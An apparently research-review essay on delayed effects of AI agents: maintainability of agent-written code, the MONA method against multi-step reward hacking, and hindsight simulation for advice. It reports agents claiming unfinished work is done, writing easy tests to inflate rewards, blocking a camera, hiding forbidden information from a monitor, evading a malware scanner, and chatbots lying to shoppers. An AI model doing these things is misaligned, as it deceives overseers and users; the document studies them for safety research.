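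Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on 100 sequences of three consecutive real changes from 50 Python projects. The agents attempted the second and third changes once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of their own. Their success rate on these later changes was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own patches, and the gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14 points.

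Most of that disadvantage came from plain mistakes. In 68% of cases, the agent's earlier code failed some of the earlier tests, which the agent had never seen, and later work almost never fixed it. The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed every test. In these cases, excluding tasks that the earlier code had already solved, agents succeeded 57.0% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers'. This is encouraging for test-based rewards, because code good enough to earn the reward was also a good basis for the next change.

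But Patel's agent-written code also caused more failures despite having passed its tests. The two results are closer than they look. If we count only whether the new task succeeded, Pan's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, while Patel's average loss on bug fixes was about 4 points. Patel's largest average loss, 8.2 points, came on tasks that reorganise existing code, and Pan left out changes that only reorganise. Pan's changes were also small, typically 17 lines in the developers' version, and poor structure has little time to cause problems in a sequence of three changes.

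People might react to AI-written code differently than agents do. For *Echoes of AI* (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2026), Borg, Hewett and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended a randomly assigned result without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it, either in how long it took to extend or in the quality of the extended code. But they ran the experiment in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. A developer was still in charge of each patch, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work alone.

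### Longer sequences of changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a longer stretch of development. In each of its 100 tasks, the agents get an old version of a project and the tests from a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) apart. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another edits the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

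Most of the 20 models broke working code in over three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half the tasks. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. Chen and colleagues did not test human programmers on the same rounds, so we don't know how often people would have broken working code.

In the SlopCodeBench experiments, agents write a program from scratch and then have to build on their own designs. Each of the 36 problems has three to eight stages, and the agents never see the tests. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. No agent completed a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the stages. The scoring is harsh, because one missed edge case in the first stage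 can make all the later ones fail.

Rising costs might just mean that the later stages are harder. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) isolates the effect of tidiness by giving agents the same tasks in clean and messy versions of the same code. It found that cleaner code made no difference to whether agents finished, but agents working in it reopened files they had already edited about a third less often. Messy code that wastes some of an agent's effort may not cause failures until much later, and until then a reward for passing tests would miss the problem.

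### What happens in real projects

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits that list an AI assistant as author or co-author, drawn from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran automatic code checkers on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and those commits introduced 484,366 problems in total, or about 17 each. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error, which make a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it.

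AI commits also cleaned up existing code, removing slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The figure was about the same for problems more than nine months old as for those less than three months old, which suggests that projects tend to fix a problem early or not at all.

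Liu and colleagues did not report the same figures for human commits, so their results can't show that AI-written code is worse than human code. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University matched 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings from a code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. Duplicated code rose by 7%, which could be chance. Further analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later work.

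One would expect this if the benefits of AI-written code arrive before its drawbacks. However, the teams chose when to adopt Cursor. A team about to build a large new feature might adopt a new tool and write a lot of complicated code at the same time, even if the tool didn't cause the complexity. Matching projects by their earlier activity reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

### Why the results differ, and whether newer models do better

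| Study | Models or tools | Who changed the code next | How much followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | The same agent | One task |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same agent | Up to two tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 models from eight companies | The same model | Up to 20 rounds |
| Orlanski and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | The same agent | Two to seven stages |
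| Borg and colleagues | AI assistants of late 2024 | Other people, without AI | One feature |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, mostly adopted August 2024 to March 2025; models unknown | The project's usual developers | Several months |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini, Devin | Anyone working on the project | Over nine months for the oldest problems |

The results are most reassuring for code that a person helped to write, or that had passed all its tests and then went through only one or two small changes, and most worrying for agents that worked alone through many changes. The field studies cover the longest periods, but they mostly count warnings and measure complexity, and neither Patel nor Pan found that such measures predict whether the next change will fail.

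Newer models do somewhat better on Orlanski's benchmark. On Snorkel AI's current *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passes 16.3% of the stages, against 14.8% for GPT-5.5, the best model in the original study. The difference is only three stages out of 196. Wasteful or duplicated lines made up 16% of GPT-6 Astra's code, compared with 32% of GPT-5.5's, but slightly more of the program's complexity sat in its most complicated functions. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 4.5 on both measures, though it ran at a higher effort setting.

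A second benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, scores solutions for taste as well as correctness. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were tied for first place, with Fable 5 scoring 34.7%. Opus 5.5 has since reached 39.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*. Models are improving, but these scores don't measure whether the next programmer would rather take over their code or a person's.

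### Work that looks finished

When a large job lacks a complete set of tests, the evaluator relies partly on the agent's own account of what it did. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often skipped the trickier parts of a large job and then said the job was done. Their reports tended to list many achievements, sometimes with checkmarks, and to leave out or play down what was missing. If he asked directly whether the agent had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't.

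Using a second AI system as a reviewer helped, but the write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer too. Runs in which the model cheated could look better than honest runs while accomplishing less. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for skipping parts of hard-to-check tasks where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. He doubts that they set out to deceive anyone.

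His evidence is mostly personal experience, and he uses agents for unusually long and difficult jobs. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result.

OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of its task. But an agent can stay within those limits and still fail to mention a problem that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

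An omission like this can turn an immediate outcome into a delayed one. The file is already missing when the evaluator gives the reward, and one sentence in the agent's report would have revealed this. Without that sentence, the evaluator may not find out until someone needs the file, and by then other people may have built on the unfinished work.

### Rewarding code for what happens later

The most direct remedy is to extend the episode, so that the agent's reward for a patch also depends on the changes that come after it. A developer could do this with a score that Chen and colleagues designed for evaluation. It rates the code after every round and takes a weighted average in which round i has weight γⁱ. Suppose one agent's ratings over three rounds are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Both average 0.5. With γ at 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the scores become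 0.46 and 0.59. When Chen and colleagues raised γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while those from Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) rose.

Longer episodes cost more. Chen and colleagues used over 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), or about 5 million for each model's attempt at each task. In Orlanski's study, running GPT-5.5 through all 36 problems cost $296, or about $8 per problem, and each problem took about half an hour. At that price, eight attempts at each of 5,000 problems would cost about $330,000. A large AI company could afford that, and half an hour is a short wait for evidence about maintenance. But *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that running tests is already expensive enough that some developers train on cheaper substitutes, such as similarity to the human patch.

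It is harder to work out how much credit the first patch deserves. A later task can fail because the earlier code was bad, the task was hard, or the agent was unlucky. Pan's method helps, since a developer can run the same later task on human code and compare the results. However, when agents succeed about half the time, a gap of 5.6 points reaches twice its standard error only after about 640 runs on each version. A very bad design takes far fewer runs to detect. If the ten pasted copies cut later success from 80% to 40%, about ten runs on each version would be enough. Training can also combine weak evidence from thousands of patches, so it doesn't need a reliable judgment of each one.

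Reviewers can give feedback without waiting for the next task. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites a method called Agentic Rubrics, which scores patches against a checklist based on the project's code, without running tests. A reviewer with this checklist could mark down the ten copies immediately. The Qwen Team notes that AI reviewers are cheap to run and can judge much more than tests do, but warns that a stronger code-generating model learns to exploit them. Human experts are harder to fool, but they can't review patches at the scale training requires.

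A developer could also subtract points for duplication or complexity, which software can measure easily. But an agent can improve the measurement without making the code easier to change. For example, it might split one complicated function into ten small ones that make sense only together. Chen and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 models already beat human programmers on a checker of conventions such as line length and naming, while all 20 did worse on an index that also reflects complexity.

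Orlanski and colleagues instructed agents to write cleaner programs. The agents' first versions were up to a third less bloated, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without the instructions. On average, each stage cost 12.1% more and correctness fell by 2.3 points. An agent rewarded only for correctness would therefore learn to ignore such instructions.

The easiest improvement is probably to keep running the tests from every earlier task, since most of the harm that Pan and colleagues measured arose where the agent's code was already failing some of them. That wouldn't catch the ten pasted copies, which work until the hospital wants messages sent by email. To penalise those, the developer has to include a later task that requires changing how messages are sent. Real project histories contain many such tasks, so an agent could learn to prepare for the kinds of change that programmers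 often need. They would help much less with requests that no earlier project has had to meet.

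## Rewarding steps an overseer approves instead of their outcomes

Making a coding agent's reward depend on later tasks lengthens the episode. Some alignment researchers would instead cut it to a single step, keep later results out of the reward, and ask the evaluator (the *overseer*, in most of this literature) how useful each step is likely to be. Training would then rely entirely on foresight feedback. Foresight is often poor, but these researchers prefer it because outcomes can mislead too. An agent that learns from outcomes learns whatever makes them look good, including tricks that nobody notices.

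Christiano proposed an early version in 2014. An *approval-directed* agent estimates how highly a person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. The quality of its decisions is therefore limited by whichever is weaker, the agent or the overseer. But Christiano expected it to fail less badly than an agent that pursues a goal of its own. A careless overseer would make the agent careless, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the fact.

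The ratings must reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that will collapse, the expected rating falls to about −9 and the agent looks for another route.

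### Grading the reasoning

Language models write out their reasoning, which gives an evaluator steps to approve. *Process supervision* scores each step of the work, while *outcome supervision* scores only the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school maths problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But 19.8% of the first model's solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 11.4% of the second's. For example, one solution included the step "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

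Reward models reduced these mistakes further. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and trained a reward model to judge whether the reasoning so far was correct. The language model then generated 96 versions of each step and continued from the one the reward model scored highest, so each step was a separate episode. After training on the results, the language model made reasoning mistakes in 3.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer.

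A reward model trained on final answers alone worked about as well, apparently because it had learned to recognise sound steps. Its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may hold only in maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

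*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) expanded human grading to 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labels on that scale are expensive, so researchers have since looked for cheaper ones. In Math-Shepherd, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is scored by how often those attempts reach the right answer. If 7 of 10 succeed, the step might score 0.7. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but notes that most step labels still come from people or from sampled continuations like Math-Shepherd's. Much of what is called process supervision is therefore outcome supervision applied to individual steps.

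### How MONA changes the objective

Even honest step scores don't solve the problem if training adds them up over the whole task, because a step can then pay off by raising the scores of later steps. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, removes that connection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe the method and test it at Google DeepMind. At step i, the two kinds of training choose the action that maximises:

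- **Ordinary training:** rᵢ + the expected value of (γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …), up to the end of the episode
- **MONA:** rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward for the current step, γ is the discount factor, and Aᵢ is the *approval*, the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because it extends only one step ahead, so all long-range planning has to come from the approval. The evaluator must give this approval without looking at what the action led to.

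Suppose that the hospital's AI system works in two steps. First it chooses how the hospital will measure waiting times, and then it runs the appointments. It could count each wait from the day the patient calls or from the day the hospital confirms the request. The second definition sounds reasonable, but the system could later produce very short waits on paper by holding back each confirmation until a slot is about to come free. The manager doesn't see this coming, and slightly prefers the first definition because it is simpler. The manager's score for each definition includes both reward and approval:

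| When the wait starts | Score for the definition | Best available score for running appointments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient calls | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Hospital confirms | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training without discounting maximises total reward, so it teaches the system to choose the confirmation date and then hold back confirmations. Under MONA, only the 0.8 and 0.7 count at the first step, so the system picks the patient's call. At the second step it earns 0.6, the most it can under that definition. Its total reward is lower than with ordinary training, but the hospital's figures are true.

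The trick is a *multi-step reward hack* because neither step works alone. The new definition doesn't help unless the system also holds back confirmations, and holding them back doesn't help if the wait is measured from the patient's call. The manager only had to score the first step lower than the alternative, and didn't have to detect the trick.

This protection can fail by bad luck. If the manager found confirmation dates easier to record and scored that definition 0.9, an agent trained with MONA would choose it too, and holding back confirmations would earn the most at the second step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent can stumble into a hack like this, but consider it much less dangerous than training that searches for one. Their view seems right for elaborate hacks, because several unlikely steps would have to look good for unrelated reasons. It is less reassuring for a hack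 whose first step is something people do anyway.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval for that action, but no later situation or reward. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. To prove this, they use a diagram of what affects what and follow the arrows from the action to everything that counts towards the score. In ordinary training, some of those paths run through later situations to later rewards, but MONA doesn't count later rewards towards the score, so these paths create no control incentives.

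The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to make its current action look better than it is, or rule out long-term goals that the agent picked up in some other way, such as from earlier training. It also assumes that the learning algorithm really ignores later rewards. The Q-learning agents that gave up today's points for tomorrow's show that an algorithm can ignore later rewards in theory and still learn to work for them.

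A myopic agent can still outperform an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step exactly equals the reward some expert could expect to collect from the next situation onwards, a perfectly trained MONA agent would earn at least as much as the expert from any starting point. The agent would be like a chess player who considers every legal move and picks the one after which a particular grandmaster would have the best chances. It would act perfectly if the expert did. Real evaluators can only estimate the expert's future reward, so the guarantee weakens as their estimates get worse.

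### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

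This arrangement encourages cheating. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides, the model can write ten correct tests that all use triangles with two equal sides. A program that always answers "yes" will pass all ten.

Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests of this kind. That model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did much worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The pattern held over ten training runs of each method. Both models received the same kinds of scores for the same steps, and the only difference was whether the program's reward also influenced how the model learned to write tests. The MONA model also tried easy tests during training, but got no extra reward for writing them.

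The result is clear, but the experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The scores also didn't reward thorough tests, so the MONA agent's better tests presumably came from tendencies it already had. A model with worse tendencies might have written poor tests under both methods.

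In a second experiment, on simulated loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to pass itself forbidden information without alerting a monitor, but training with MONA did not.

The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares, where longer plans are easy to study. An agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box that went in and lost 0.01 points with every move, and the episode ended as soon as a camera detected a box going in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole by first blocking the camera's view with one of them. Farquhar and colleagues calculated how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position, and used that value in place of an evaluator's approval.

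They then varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count before the approval takes over. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task, but even with large errors, they could find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

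So an evaluator's foresight doesn't have to be perfect, at least if its errors are random. But agents hacked more with very noisy approval than with none, although those without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Developers who doubt their evaluator can't compensate by extending the horizon indefinitely, because agents start hacking again when the horizon is long enough.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

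MONA also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The training was still myopic, but the hack returned. The agent learned to slant its first step so that the frozen copy would pick up the hidden information and make the decision that scored well.

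Math-Shepherd grades steps in much the same way. This does little harm in maths, because sound reasoning is usually the easiest way to the right answer. But where a trick can produce a good score, the method will give the trick's first step a good grade.

Farquhar and colleagues rank approval methods by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest and most restrictive method, the evaluator imagines finishing the task personally and approves only steps that would help. In a looser method, which they expect will often be best, the evaluator predicts how useful a step will be if the AI system carries on. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier, especially when the AI system itself completes the simulated task. The method that depends most on outcomes is ordinary training, in which the evaluator runs the whole plan in the real world and rewards the result.

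Prediction markets are a borderline case. The paper lists them among the ways to produce approval, along with tournaments and entire research projects, but warns that the evaluator may not know what the traders know. The researchers now say that the person giving approval must not consult a highly accurate simulator of the future, and they give a prediction market as an example.

The hospital example shows why. Suppose the manager asks a market to forecast how well the appointments will score under each of the two definitions, instead of judging the definitions directly. The traders realise that the definition based on confirmation dates will let the system report tiny waits. They have no reason to tell anyone, so they bet on a score of 1.0 for that definition and 0.6 for the other. The manager approves the definition with the higher price, and MONA trains the system to use the trick that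 MONA was meant to prevent. This outcome would be more likely if the traders were better at forecasting.

Accurate prediction does harm here because the market predicts the *score*, which the trick corrupts. A forecast of patients' actual waiting times would help the manager, but the market can pay out on that forecast only if someone measures the waits reliably. The same worry leads the researchers to object to hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues recommend.

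### Replacing the perfect approver with a trained one

People can't approve every step of a large training run, so a trained model would have to do most of the approving. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this on the grid with the camera. Heath first used the original researchers' released data to confirm their results for neural-network agents, then replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to estimate it.

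| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and this one usually failed to get even one box into the hole. The runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, and Heath tried most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the hack.

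The learned approver also had the advantage of training data that identified the hack, which it needed to estimate how likely each move was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the hack. This advantage would be hard to reproduce because MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has recognised.

These experiments are far simpler than the work of a modern agent. Those with language models had only two steps, and those with longer plans took place on a small grid. The method prevented the hacks that the researchers had built into the tasks, but the experiments didn't measure how much useful ability a large model would lose on tasks with hundreds of steps.

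### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into a single step. RLHF already rewards a chatbot one answer at a time, so MONA would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, which users could reward in the answer where it appeared. In the test-writing experiment, the model could also cheat in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The researchers discouraged this with a separate penalty for long programs.

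Developers therefore must choose the size of a step carefully. Farquhar and colleagues advise making it no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in a single step. Asking a manager to approve every click would be too slow, but a manager who approves a two-year timetable as one step is again judging a long plan before seeing its results. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for systems far more capable than people.

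The method also sacrifices good ideas that the evaluator can't appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognised it as brilliant. An evaluator judging each move by how useful it seemed would have marked it down. Uesato and colleagues give another example, the layout of computer chips. A developer can train a system to do this by measuring power consumption and area, but grading each layout decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

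Giving up such moves in Go would weaken play and gain nothing, because the rules determine who has won. In most other work, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the evaluator can't tell which. The case for MONA is strongest when developers distrust the score and a failure that looks like success would be very harmful.

For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor for reward hacking and fix what they found, rather than reward steps that an overseer approves. Monitoring and fixing has worked fairly well against the cheating that the Qwen Team could detect in its coding agents.

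Penalizing an agent when a monitor flags it can teach the agent to evade the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is assigned to make money online and starts emailing ransomware, which a scanner detects. If developers then use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless its evaluator thought compressing the code looked useful.

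MONA's biggest limitation for delayed outcomes is that it adds no foresight. A manager who can't foresee that chronic patients will drift away will still approve the timetable that sends them to whichever doctor is free. MONA only removes the incentive to find multi-step plans that exploit what the manager can't foresee, and an honest mistake can do the same damage. But the manager can consider the current situation when judging the next step. If many chronic patients have stopped coming after 18 months, the manager can approve steps to bring them back, if they are still willing to come.

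## Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome

Another approach tries to supply the foresight the evaluator lacks. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the assistant advises a simulated user, who decides what to do. A *world model*, a system that predicts the results of actions, then generates the outcome. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues argued that delaying people's feedback would also help. Simulation avoids the wait without exposing anyone to the results of bad advice.

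### Foresight value and hindsight value

RLHS is based on a distinction between two ways of valuing advice. Both add up how well things go for the user over some number of later steps, averaged over possible states of the world. The *foresight value* weights those states by what the user or evaluator believes after the conversation, while the *hindsight value* weights them by the world model's probabilities. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making people more optimistic.

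In one of Liang's test cases, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If a false claim about option A leaves the shopper 90% sure that it has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

| What the assistant says | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
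|---|---|---|---|
| "None of them has 8K" (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "Option A has 8K" (false) | Buys option A | 0.8 | −1 |

Foresight feedback rewards the lie that the television has 8K, and would reward a more convincing lie more. Hindsight feedback protects against this, because a more convincing lie only makes the bad purchase more likely. This protection depends on keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, since the simulation might otherwise reflect the sales talk and give the television 8K.

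Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no incentive to deceive, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. But the assistant can still learn to exploit errors it didn't cause. If the world model wrongly predicts that every extended warranty will pay for itself, the assistant will learn to recommend extended warranties, because the simulated outcomes will make that advice look good.

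### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, the shop's chatbot was Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. It could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the shopper had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for both the human evaluator and the world model. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,860 when a suitable product was available for $1,438 scored 0.77.

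When the evaluator rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, ratings rose during training while the shoppers' true utility fell. By the end, the average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With simulated hindsight, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average utility was higher, at 0.18.

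Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one version, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
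|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The later differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios and took about five minutes, and nobody was spending their own money.

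### What the simulator had to know

The outcome in these experiments was a single checkable fact that the product data already contained. To simulate a purchase, the world model only had to output whether the television had 8K, so an evaluator with the same data could have caught the lie without any simulation. The results are therefore strong evidence against rewarding advice based on ratings from people who can't check it, but weak evidence that simulation can replace foresight in judging a two-year plan. Liang and colleagues also tried the chatbot's own, less accurate model as the simulator, and utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, although each simulation still covered only one purchase.

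Even an accurate simulation of what happened can leave out a better alternative. In one case, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable machines at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said the $950 machine was the only suitable one. The shopper bought it and the racks were adjustable, so the outcome didn't reveal the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator the full information. For a hospital timetable, the equivalent would be to simulate each alternative timetable too, since the manager needs to know what difference the plan made.

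The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping it after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible one-step reward. With γ at 0.99 and R at 1, the largest possible difference in value is 100, and the limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. The proof covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the simulated steps are correct.

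### Errors in long simulated futures

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, measured how misleading a simulation can be. They had an AI agent do household tasks in a simulation of ALFWorld, a text-based game, with a language model generating the game's replies. The agent completed 97% of the tasks in the simulation, but the same actions completed only 3% when replayed in the real game.

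In one run, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with a command that the game doesn't support. The simulator's output showed the box in place, and the rest of the simulated run was consistent with this mistake. An evaluator who read it would have seen a competent agent finishing its task.

A replay can't adapt, so the 3% exaggerates the problem for an agent that can see a command fail and try another. In the real game, the agent succeeded on 93% of tasks. But someone who approves a fixed plan because it worked in simulation can't rely on such corrections.

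Long and colleagues built a better simulator, which tracked the state of the game and used records of earlier play. With it, the agent succeeded on 88% of tasks in simulation and 85% on replay. In a second game, about science experiments, the agent still did better in simulation (87.5%) than on replay (60%).

Imperfect simulators can still be useful for training. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), agents that practised in simulated environments improved by up to 47 percentage points, although the simulator passed 96.8% of consistency checks in the first five steps but 91.7% after step 25. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that robots learned more from longer imagined sequences, within the range tested. One of the rival simulators in that study began to diverge substantially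 from reality about halfway through some of the 100-step sequences.

In these cases, researchers can quickly test the trained system in the real environment and discard a bad simulator, but they can't do that for a ten-year plan. A simulator's average accuracy is also a poor guide once a planner searches for plans that score well. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that the planner may exploit the simulator's errors and choose plans that could never succeed in reality.

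### Simulated people

RLHS also needs an accurate model of how people respond to advice. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained assistants in conversations with different simulated users, then tested them on 283 real people. When an ordinary language model played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time, even though its rewards had risen during training. The figure was 58% when the simulator had learned from real users' messages.

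One reason may be that language models are easier to please than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often gave higher ratings.

Simulating someone who has been misled seems to be especially hard. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models playing students with a particular misconception tended to abandon it as soon as they received feedback, whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception. Real people often hold on to false beliefs longer. A simulated user who recovers too easily from bad advice would make the advice look harmless. Liang's simulated shoppers made the same choices as people 95% of the time, but choosing one of three televisions is much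 easier to simulate.

Newer work covers longer conversations, but not the months that follow them. Suh's simulated conversations had at most five exchanges. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also trained assistants over several turns, and got better results when the simulated user supplied the reward than when a separate AI judge did. Both studies based the reward on judgments of the conversation itself.

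Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a year-long study of cancer specialists that shows the kind of outcome this misses. In the study, AI at first made the specialists more productive but gradually eroded their expertise. To show an evaluator that outcome, a simulator would have to predict how skills fade over a year of use. Denton and colleagues note that evidence of such effects seldom reaches the people training models and is hard to trace to any particular behaviour of the AI system.

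*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking changes in users, such as lost skills, and using the results as a reward. The same records could make simulators more realistic, but collecting them takes as long as the effects take to appear. Someone must also decide which effects count as harm. A doctor might willingly lose some skill at routine work for more time with patients. Denton and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained for people's long-term good could become paternalistic.

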